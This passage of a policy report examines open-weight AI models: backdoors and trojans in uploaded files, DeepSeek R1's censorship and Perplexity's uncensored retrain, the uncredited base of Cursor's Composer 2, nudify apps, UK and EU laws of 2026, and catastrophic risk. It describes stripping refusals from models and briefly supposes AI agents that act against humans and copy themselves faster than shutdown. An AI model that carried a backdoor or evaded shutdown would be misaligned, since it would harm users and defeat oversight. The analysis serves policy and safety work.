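Paid criminal chatbots may matter less than their notoriety suggests. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) concludes that the market has moved past the early hype about them and that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine work such as drafting phishing messages.

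### Protecting buyers but not victims

Ratings can protect buyers from fraud but, like the rankings of open models, they don't measure harm to anyone else. Drug ratings still prevent some harm, because they help buyers avoid contaminated batches. But buyers of phishing tools give high ratings to the ones that deceive people well, so more reliable ratings make it easier for criminals to find harmful tools.

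For the same reason, damaging trust among criminals could protect the public. Police could expose fake reviews or run fraudulent listings, so that buyers no longer knew whom to pay. Journalists could report that researchers paid for three well-known services and received nothing, which would probably put off more customers than an article about how dangerous the services are. However, disappointed buyers may turn to free models, which they can use without a seller.

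Sophos describes a website for making AI models, promoted on a Telegram channel, that displays positive comments from its users. The site's owner can delete any complaint, so even buyers can learn little from the comments about whether the product works.

### Free files and hidden backdoors

Someone who uploads a free model can't steal a customer's payment. Users can also try the model before relying on it, and if it is bad, they lose only a little time. Reputation should therefore matter less for free models than in a drug market, just as it matters less for a pill with recognisable markings.

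The exception is a fault that users can't see, such as the trojans that researchers found in November 2026 among supposedly uncensored models. Another example is a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. An uploader who plants a backdoor may gain far more than a seller who keeps a payment, because it could affect everybody who uses the file.

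Reputation is a weak defence against backdoors. Friedman and Resnick assumed that everyone could see each name's past behaviour. A drug buyer knows within weeks whether a parcel has arrived, but a chatbot user may never discover a backdoor, or may blame something else for the damage. In the earlier example, a seller who could open new accounts for free lost about $3,200 if their good name was ruined. If the chance of being caught is only one in ten, the expected cost of cheating falls to $320.

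Fear of backdoors could still lead users to prefer uploaders they know, but there seems to be no direct evidence that it does. Downloads are uneven. Fewer than 8% of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found had over 10,000 downloads, yet the average was above 10,000. A few accounts also make most of the compressed copies. Both patterns could arise because popular uploaders are quick, reliable and easy to find. Researchers could test the role of fear by checking whether little-known uploaders lost more downloads than established ones after the November reports.

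Even an uploader with an excellent record of sharing files that work can unknowingly pass on a backdoor in someone else's model that they have compressed. Comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the original's doesn't help, because compression changes the fingerprint. Users therefore have to trust both the uploader and the original maker, and may know only the uploader's name.

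## Branded products built on open weights

Many people use open-weight models through a company's app or website, without downloading the weights. The company has a reputation to protect and can usually change its product for every customer at once. However, other people's copies of the weights stay the same unless the company publishes the new version and those people switch to it.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

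The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, both in a free app and as open weights. Much of the early criticism of the app was about users' data, which went to servers in China. Italy's privacy regulator ordered a block on the app within days, and Australia banned it from government devices in February. These objections did not apply to a business that ran the weights on its own computers, because DeepSeek received no data from it. Amazon was among the companies that hosted a copy. *Relative Bias* (2025) compared that copy with DeepSeek's own version on 100 questions about US politics and found the results nearly indistinguishable.

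Critics also objected to R1's answers about Chinese politics, and this problem was in the weights themselves. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them and gave stock answers favourable to China to the rest. Because the researchers chose these questions for being censored, they also tested 30 new ones on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics.

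Official web chatbots often blocked questions that the downloaded models would answer. A company that hosted R1 itself could therefore avoid that filter, but not the restrictions DeepSeek had trained into the model. R1 still summarised and translated articles on the same subjects with no sign of censorship.

A business that tested R1 only on mathematics and coding might not have noticed its censorship. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples. A small Qwen model trained on that set gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, but its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed.

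### Perplexity's retrained version

Perplexity, an American AI search company, wanted to use R1 in its product. It said it could not do so "without first mitigating its bias and censorship", eWeek reported. In one of its examples, R1 was asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price and responded with the Chinese government's position.

Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained DeepSeek's R1 to answer them. It did not disclose the source of the example answers used in training, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Perplexity released the model in February 2025 as R1 1776, named after the year of American independence. The model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, in which people and AI models judged whether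 the answers were evasive. Perplexity called the model fully "uncensored" and reported that it matched the original in mathematics and reasoning.

Outsiders largely confirmed the first result. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to R1 1776 and found no censored answers, but they had more doubts about its accuracy. For 600 of the questions, they compared its answers with those they had obtained from the original R1 using a technique that left the weights unchanged. One OpenAI model judged the original R1's answer more factual in 58% of cases, and another did so in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

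These comparisons don't show how often either model was wrong, because the judges only picked the better answer. The researchers were also promoting their own technique as a cheaper alternative to retraining. Still, a model that answers every question can mislead people in a way that an obvious refusal does not, and Perplexity's test for evasiveness would not have caught misleading answers.

A second problem affected a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that the unquantised file answered questions about Chinese politics, but a copy quantised to 8 bits refused to discuss ten groups of topics, including Tiananmen Square. Perplexity had checked the unquantised file, then served the quantised one to paying customers. One of its engineers confirmed this, and the company had fixed the problem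 by 8 April 2025.

It is less clear how much this smaller model censored to begin with. Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek's own 70-billion-weight version censored its answers to only 0.15% of their questions, while Rager and colleagues found that it refused to discuss a wide range of Chinese political topics. The two teams used different questions, which may explain some of the disagreement.

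Perplexity could correct the version on its own servers for everyone, but not the quantised copies that others had made. The model card lists 12 quantised versions and 11 further fine-tunes. Ollama's library shows 405,500 downloads of R1 1776. Home users mostly run quantised models, so some of them may have had a version that refused again without knowing it. Rager and colleagues tested only one kind of compression, and other kinds could behave differently.

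R1 1776 is still the clearest case of a company improving an open model for its own product and then giving the improvement away. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that Perplexity published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. Anyone who objected to R1's political answers could therefore switch, but nobody had to. Hugging Face lists R1 1776 as one of 285 fine-tunes of R1, and the original remained the most downloaded of the models created in the year to August 2025.

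### Cursor and the missing credit

In March 2026 Cursor, the maker of a popular AI coding tool, launched Composer 2 as its own new model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer discovered this within hours from a model name in the tool's network traffic, VentureBeat reported, and the post about it drew 2.6 million views. A Cursor executive soon confirmed the connection. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

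Cursor had trained Kimi much further before releasing it as Composer 2. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases. The first improved the model's knowledge of code. The second used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The executive estimated that Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used to train Composer 2.

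Some users asked whether Cursor had broken Kimi's licence, which requires products earning more than $20 million a month to display the model's name prominently. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it had access to Kimi through an authorised partnership with a hosting company, Fireworks AI. The statement doesn't mention the naming rule, so it is unclear whether the partnership exempted Cursor from it.

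The criticism changed what Cursor told its customers. Rush named Kimi K2.5 and thanked the team behind it in *A technical report on Composer 2*, on the company's website. When Composer 2.5 came out, Cursor listed "Built on Kimi K2.5" among the main points of its announcement. The complaints had been about the missing credit, not the model's behaviour, so they gave Cursor no reason to change the weights.

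The discovery depended partly on luck. Cursor had blocked this way of inspecting traffic for its previous model, and quickly blocked it again after the developer's post. If Composer 2 had done something harmful while its origin was secret, Cursor would have taken all the blame. Outsiders would not have known to check whether the fault came from Kimi, or to warn other companies that used it.

### Undressing apps and face-swap apps

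The British company that blocked Australians from its three nudify services had openly advertised undressing "any girl" and offered options for "schoolgirl" images and a "sex mode", according to eSafety. The regulator, which also got Hugging Face to change its terms, did not name the company or the model behind the services, so it is unclear whether they used open weights.

The type of model probably made little difference to the result, because the company ran the services itself and could block users in a whole country whether it had downloaded the model or rented it. eSafety announced no change for users elsewhere.

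Openly advertised services are the easiest to find. Apple and Google have removed many nudify apps from their stores after press reports, but other apps can produce similar pictures without advertising it. For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched both stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps. They could test only 155, because the others lacked the right feature, didn't work or had disappeared.

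In each app the researchers tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body. They used four pairs of AI-generated pictures of men and women with light and dark skin.

| Result | Apple | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four swaps | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Blocked some | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Blocked all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

The researchers supplied the nude pictures, so the test shows whether an app filters nudity, not whether it can undress someone in a photograph, though the difference may not matter to the victim. The existing filters were also unreliable. Of the 16 apps that blocked only some swaps, eight failed only on pictures of people with dark skin.

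None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned making nudes. Most of the developers probably wanted to sell a toy for joke photographs and never added a filter, though a few may have known that the apps could be used to make nudes. Of the 52 apps whose terms banned sexually explicit content, 36 still allowed all four swaps.

Daffalla and colleagues found no link between an app's popularity and its safety, so users don't seem to choose apps based on whether they have a filter. Similarly, rankings of open models give little weight to harm to people who don't use the model. Many of the apps' developers also have little public reputation. Only three of the 70 Android apps came from developers in the United States, while 13 came from India and ten from China.

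Apple and Google are much better known, and they can set one rule for every app. Google already requires apps that generate content with AI to block prohibited material, while Apple has no such specific rule. That may be why Google's store did better, but 59% of its apps still failed, so Google evidently doesn't enforce the rule consistently. The stores also have some financial leverage, since 61 of the 109 apps that allowed every swap charged for the feature.

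Developers could fix most of these apps quickly. Of the 98 whose privacy policies mentioned face data, 81 processed it on servers, where the developer could add a filter for all users at once. The audit did not identify the models behind the apps, so it isn't known how many use open weights. The European Union's new ban is meant to cover such apps as well as openly advertised ones.

### A brand that sells fewer refusals

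Reputational pressure works differently on a company whose customers pay for the behaviour that others object to. Venice.ai sells access to 144 AI models, including well-known ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also promotes uncensored models under its own name. For one of these, it commissioned the maker of the Dolphin models to modify an official Mistral release. The resulting model reportedly refuses only 2.2% of the time, and Venice has advertised it as the most uncensored model yet.

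A news report that this model answers dangerous questions could bring Venice new customers. The company charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its basic uncensored model and $0.50 for one designed for role play. It also sells a model whose refusals someone removed with the same automated tool that hobbyists use.

Venice's model has spread well beyond Venice's own service. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use either the model or Venice's paid connection to it, including ordinary chatbots and coding assistants, and at least one imitation of WormGPT. Venice could cut off a project that uses the paid connection, but not one that runs any of the 73 copies hobbyists have made of the model.

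Venice's suppliers may still be able to put pressure on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reputations to protect and could refuse to let Venice resell their models. Payment companies could make demands like those that led Civitai to ban models of real people. There is no public sign that any of them has done so.

### Who took the blame, and where the changes went

| Product | Who took the blame | What changed | Did the change reach published weights? |
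|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Perplexity trained a version to answer censored questions | Yes, in a separate model that users could choose |
| Composer 2 | Cursor | Cursor began to name Kimi as the base | No, only its announcements changed |
| British nudify services | The company that ran them | It blocked Australian users | No |
| Face-swap apps | Mainly Apple and Google, for lax rules | No change reported | No |
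| Venice's uncensored model | Venice, if anyone | No change reported | No, and others had already copied the weights |

In each case the criticism fell mostly on whoever the public could see. DeepSeek is the only original developer in the table that took much of the blame, and it had released an app under its own name. Moonshot got free publicity from the Cursor affair. Mistral seems to have escaped criticism over Venice's model, which is reasonable because someone else removed the refusals.

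The one change that reached published weights made a model refuse less, probably because developers have more to gain from releasing such a change. Perplexity could expect people to want a version of R1 that answered more questions, and releasing it brought the company attention. A face-swap developer could also publish a good nudity filter, but the people it was meant to stop would not install it.

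A company that puts an open model into a product for schools or banks has good reason to choose a version that won't embarrass it. If enough of these companies avoided models with a bad record, developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba would have a commercial reason to improve their next official releases, which most users of open weights would then get. None of these cases shows this happening with safety, but Perplexity made a similar decision when it refused to use R1 unmodified.

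The influence of such customers depends on their alternatives. VentureBeat argued in March 2026 that Cursor had few strong Western alternatives to Kimi, which would have made a threat to leave unconvincing. The largest customers can also stop using open weights altogether. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. That would give it full control over its product, but Moonshot would lose a prominent customer with a reputation to protect.

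## Laws that apply to the model itself: the UK and EU rules of 2026

Criminal law can affect app developers and uploaders who have no reputation or customers to lose, because they can still go to prison if the police can find them.

Earlier laws, such as the US Take It Down Act and Australia's codes, mostly dealt with images or the companies that host them. In 2026 the UK created offences that apply to model files, and the EU banned certain AI systems from its market. The EU also has rules for developers of large models, and members of the US Congress have proposed such rules.

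### Child abuse image generators in UK law

It was already illegal in the UK to make, possess or distribute AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but the models that offenders had adapted to make them were legal, according to the Home Office's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Offenders trained ordinary models on large collections of abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sold the results. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page with links to models for generating images of 128 named victims.

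Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating, or helping to create, child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Section 72 covers England and Wales, and the next two sections create the same offence in Northern Ireland and Scotland.

The definition of a "thing" includes programs, services and "information in electronic form". A file of weights is information in electronic form, so the offence can cover a LoRA on its own. Possession is an offence, so the law also applies to copies on people's own computers, which a hub can't delete.

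The offence depends on what the model was made or adapted for. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the base model most popular with offenders, but its developers built it as a general image generator, and according to the factsheet, the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The purpose of a LoRA may be harder to establish. A LoRA made by a parent to put a child's face on holiday cards could be technically very similar to one made by an offender for abuse images. Prosecutors would need other evidence, such as the training pictures or the forum where the maker shared the file.

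People have a defence if they received a model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they possessed or supplied one without knowing or having cause to suspect what it was. The accused has to prove either defence. The police, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the online safety regulator, have defences for their work. According to the factsheet, ministers can also allow approved organisations to possess these models for testing. Without such permission, a safety researcher could risk prosecution for keeping a model to test it.

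A hub commits no offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it knows. Like Hugging Face's Australian terms, this gives a hub little reason to look for bad files, but a charity or a victim can report one, and the hub can then no longer claim it did not know. Section 77 creates a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, for people who run, maintain or moderate an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse, which fits an offenders' forum much better than a general hub.

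The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but section 72 did not take effect then. In late August, the government's legislation website still listed the section as not in force.

### Nudify tools in England and Wales

The parallel offence for intimate images, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, took effect on 29 June 2026. Only some of the Act's provisions started that day, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Section 99 criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a tool for generating fake intimate images of a person, with a maximum sentence of three years. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), two ministers explained that the offence would cover apps, websites, AI models and bots, and apply only in England and Wales.

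Keeping a nudify model on a laptop does not break section 99, because the offence does not cover possession. Using the model to make a fake intimate picture of an adult without consent is a separate crime. Hanson and Levitt wrote that the ban was aimed at those who design and supply the tools and profit from them.

The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that somebody made or supplied the tool for this use. A maker therefore can't avoid liability just by claiming to have intended a different use. Choosing suggestive sample pictures over explicit ones may help an uploader get past a moderator, but a court could also consider what the uploader wrote about the model elsewhere.

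The most important defence for open weights is that the accused took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. A website can filter requests and check outputs, but someone who publishes weights has to act before release, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Courts have not yet decided whether a safeguard that users can easily remove counts as a reasonable step.

Both offences apply to companies as well as individuals (Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime*, 2026), and managers who consent to the crime are personally liable. The British company behind the three nudify services would now risk prosecution for serving anyone. The offence extends to acts abroad by UK nationals and UK companies. How it applies to an American hub or a foreign uploader is less clear and may depend on whether sending a file to a British user counts as supplying it in England.

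The Act also gives online services 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid report. This duty covers only images, so a victim can't use it to demand the removal of the model that made them.

### What the EU has banned

The EU's ban was a late addition to a law meant to simplify its AI rules. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal did not contain it, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The member states' governments added it in March 2026, and the European Parliament backed a similar ban. It became part of Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, and companies had until 2 December to comply.

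The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The final wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits a provider from putting such a system on the market or into service in either of two situations:

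1. The system is intended to make this material.
2. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

The second situation makes the ban much broader than one on openly advertised nudify apps. If a company built a background-removal app on one of the image editors that failed the AI Forensics audit, it would need safeguards even if it never mentioned nudity. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises providers of general image, video and audio models to prioritise filtering their training data, inputs and outputs.

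According to the introduction to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers should also respond when people get round these safeguards, but what they have to do depends on how they released the system, for example as open source. The EU therefore does not seem to expect developers to recall copies when they have no way to do so.

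Much depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. Suppose a developer trains an image model to refuse requests for nudity, and a hobbyist removes the refusals in a few minutes with an automated tool. One could argue that changing a model's weights is always significant, which would make the hobbyist responsible for the result. But if anyone can make the change that quickly and without expertise, the developer should have expected it and used stronger safeguards. This reading would push developers to remove dangerous abilities during training rather than rely on refusals alone.

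The ban does not cover consensual erotica, medical images, cartoons or pictures that show no identifiable person. A system meant for making intimate images of real people must include a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. The operator of a website could ask for proof of consent before the site produces a picture, but it is hard to see how the uploader of a freely downloadable model could do the same.

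Deployers, the AI Act's term for people and organisations that use an AI system, break the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who uses AI at home to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph is a matter for national criminal law.

A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The percentage is the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million. But for small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act sets the maximum at the lower of the two, so an app developer with sales of €2 million a year would face at most €140,000.

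### Are bare weights an AI system?

The AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those that fall under Article 5, so a permissive licence does not exempt a nudify system.

It is harder to say whether a file of weights is a system. According to the introduction to the original AI Act, a model needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. On that reading, a demo on Hugging Face is a system, but the weights behind it are only a model. A LoRA is even further from being a system, because it needs a base model as well as software to run it.

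The 2026 regulation offers some support for a broader reading. Its examples of safeguards include refusal training and cleaning the training data, both of which happen inside the model. It also reflects an expectation that some systems will have open-source releases, but those releases could consist of weights and the software that runs them. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

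Volunteers may fall outside the ban for another reason. Under the AI Act, putting a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if the supplier charges nothing. A company that gives away a model to attract customers would probably meet that condition, but the Discord members who re-uploaded Civitai's deleted models for free probably would not.

The UK offences avoid both problems because they cover any electronic information and apply whether or not a business is involved. The table applies the three rules to examples like those in earlier sections.

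| Example | UK child abuse image offence | Intimate-image offence in England and Wales | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA made for child abuse images | Covers making, supply and possession, once in force | Aimed at other material | Probably only as part of a system |
| LoRA made for undressing adults | Not covered | Covers making and supply | Probably only as part of a system |
| Commercial image editor with no filter | Probably not covered | Depends on what a reasonable person would think it is for | Covered if it readily makes the banned images |
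| Uncensored language model that writes only text | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The last row includes most of the thousands of uncensored models that 10a Labs counted. A model that helps with fraud or malware may lead its user to commit a crime, but none of these three rules makes it illegal to publish the model.

### The one-third rule for modified models

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. These rules cover models themselves, so they apply whether or not weights count as a system. Developers must produce technical documentation, among other things, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". The Commission has been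 able to fine developers under these rules since 2 August 2026.

Someone who modifies a model may become the provider of a new general-purpose model, with duties of their own. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

Take a language model with eight billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

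6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Now suppose someone removes the model's refusals by training it on another ten million tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The threshold is 500,000 times higher. To reach it, the modifier would have to train the model on five trillion tokens, which would be very wasteful if the only aim was to stop it refusing requests.

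Other modifications do cross the threshold. A Cursor executive estimated that Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2. If that is right, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot did, or nine times the threshold, and would count as a provider under the guidelines if it offers the model in the EU. Somebody who published an uncensored Kimi would almost certainly not count as one.

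Computing power is easy to measure, and the high threshold presumably spares hospitals and small firms that adapt a model for ordinary work. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety, since removing most of a model's refusals can take very little of it. A better rule might also cover changes that remove a safeguard, though regulators would then have to decide which changes do that, and a language tutor who fine-tunes a model could weaken its refusals by accident.

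The ban in Article 5 applies regardless of the one-third rule. Someone who turns an image model into a commercial undressing app is the provider of a prohibited system, however little computing power the change took.

### Proposals in the US Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law on the models themselves. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were before Congress or in draft by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

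The proposals differ in how far they would go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

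Requiring approval before release suits open-weight models better than any action a regulator can take afterwards, because the developer still controls every copy at that point. It would not affect models that are already public or those that foreign developers release from abroad.

Liability could also change what developers release, since they would have to pay for harm to people who never used the model. But it is hard to decide who should pay when a hobbyist has removed the safeguards. Few companies may risk publishing weights if the original developer is always liable, but if only the hobbyist is, that person may be anonymous or unable to pay victims.

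### Can a ban work if copies remain?

Opponents of banning open models can point out that nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, and that a deleted model can soon reappear, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. Researchers and businesses that obey a ban could lose a useful model while offenders keep their copies.

Supporters can reply that a law can be useful without removing every copy. Nobody can retrieve every copy of child sexual abuse images either, but few people think possessing them should be legal. A ban also gives hubs, app stores and payment companies a reason to act. Where supply depends on a few active accounts, even a few successful cases could disrupt it.

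Both arguments are sound, but they apply best to different bans. Suppose a ban leads 90% of lawful users and half of abusers to give up a model. If a general image model has 10,000 lawful users and 100 abusers, banning it stops 50 abusers and takes the model away from 9,000 lawful users. If a LoRA made for undressing has 100 abusers and ten lawful users, perhaps researchers, banning it also stops 50 abusers but affects only nine lawful users. The second ban is much easier to justify, even though half the abusers evade it in both cases. The UK offences are closer to the second ban because they depend on what a tool is for.

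Deterrence also requires some chance of being caught, and the police have few ways to detect a model that someone runs offline. The new Act lets UK border officers make travellers unlock devices that the officers reasonably suspect contain abuse material. A scan takes about 15 seconds, according to the Home Office factsheet, but it detects only known abuse images. It would miss a model file unless the authorities also built a database of known models, and even then an offender could defeat exact matching by compressing the file.

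The new laws are recent and have little record in court. Nobody could be prosecuted under section 72 before it took effect, and the EU's ban had applied for only three days by 5 December. Section 99 had been in force for longer, but the police did not receive official guidance on it until 15 October, when the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The charity Refuge warns that conviction rates for intimate image abuse are "woefully low" and that police and prosecutors need better training.

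Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, officials have so far relied mainly on talks with companies. They expect to use their formal powers when talks are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. This approach may work with Alibaba or Mistral, which have lawyers and European customers, but officials would first have to identify a pseudonymous uploader.

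## Do models beyond public pressure matter for catastrophic risk?

The UK and EU bans on image tools address harms that grow with the number of users. If a law or a scandal halves the use of undressing models, it probably spares about half the victims. Catastrophic risk may not fall in proportion to use, because one successful attack could kill thousands of people. Removing half of the dangerous models might halve that risk or leave it unchanged.

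### When one copy is enough

People who worry about catastrophic harm from AI have different risks in mind. One is misuse, in which a single person uses a model to help make a biological weapon or launch a crippling cyberattack. Another is that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, act against human interests without being told to. The slowest is a change in the values that most AI systems express and act on.

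In a hypothetical world with 1,000 equally popular models, public pressure gets the owners of 900 to repair them but can't get the other 100 repaired.

For misuse, suppose that 100 people want to commit mass murder, and that each has a 1% chance of succeeding with a model that will help and no chance without one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The repairs don't change this, because each person needs only one model and still has 100 unrepaired ones to choose from. The risk falls only if fewer people get an unrepaired model. If the trouble of finding and running one makes half of them give up, the chance drops to 39%, and if 90 give up, it drops to 10%.

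For values, the share of models that public pressure can't reach matters a great deal, while a single bad copy hardly matters. Suppose that every model flatters its users in half of all conversations, and that a repair cuts this to 10% in the models that receive it. If public pressure gets 90% of models repaired, the average falls from 50% to 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%. If it reaches only 40% of models, the average is 34%.

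A disaster might require harmful agents to control a large share of the available computing power, or it might require only one such agent. If human staff and well-behaved agents can contain harmful agents that control less than a fifth of the computing power, then cutting the harmful agents' share from 30% to 10% prevents a disaster, and cutting it further to 1% adds little. But a single agent is enough to cause a disaster if it can do irreparable damage before anybody notices, or copy itself faster than people can shut it down.

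### How far behind open models are

A model also has to be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on the market. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka measured the lag by finding when a closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined index of ability tests.

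The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It has grown every day since and will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their true lead may be longer.

Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026. The best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 160 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

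Other testers have found different gaps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the previous GLM, released in June. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar to a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and to one from February 2026 in hacking. By those tests, open models were closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, the reverse of the later figures. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the same model four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Because these estimates differ, it is safer to say the gap is several months than to infer a trend from any two of them.

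Test scores may also make open models look better than they are at real work. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, the closed models did best on the well-defined tasks, while the open models struggled even with those.

### What a few months can buy

AISI calls the gap "preparation time", because defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. In April 2026 the company withheld it from the public and gave it to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

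But fixing a flaw can reveal it. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can work backwards from the fix to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to do this for each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It succeeded every time, producing a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers had first spent over $100,000 setting up and testing the experiment. They spent about as much again on Google's Chrome, without success. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, has since fixed.

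The gap between open and closed models delays what open models can do but doesn't limit what they will eventually be able to do. A dangerous level of skill remains dangerous even after closed models have moved well beyond it. In cybersecurity, defenders may still keep the advantage if they use the delay well, because they can repair software in days. Biological threats are harder to defend against, because developing, making and distributing a vaccine can easily take longer than the present gap.

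Hardware adds some delay for people working alone. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. But a criminal could rent suitable machines or buy access from someone who has them. Models that fit on a home computer's graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year, according to an August 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

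### What models will do for a terrorist

Tech Against Terrorism designed its pilot test of models with their guardrails removed, mentioned earlier, to measure how much models help with terrorism in general. In July 2026 it graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The test covered 26 of the 152 ways the group had listed to misuse AI for terrorism. Each request was a single text message, with no follow-up and no trick to get round a refusal. The testers stated an openly harmful purpose, gave no purpose, or worded the request as a question from a researcher. They compared the answers with what a competent person could find through web searches.

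| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers giving real help beyond an ordinary search | About a third |
| Full refusals | 57% |
| Answers that warned of the danger and then helped anyway | 15% |
| Compliance when the stated purpose was harmful | 17% |
| Compliance when the stated purpose was research | 42% |
| Compliance by the two models without guardrails | 89% and 100% |

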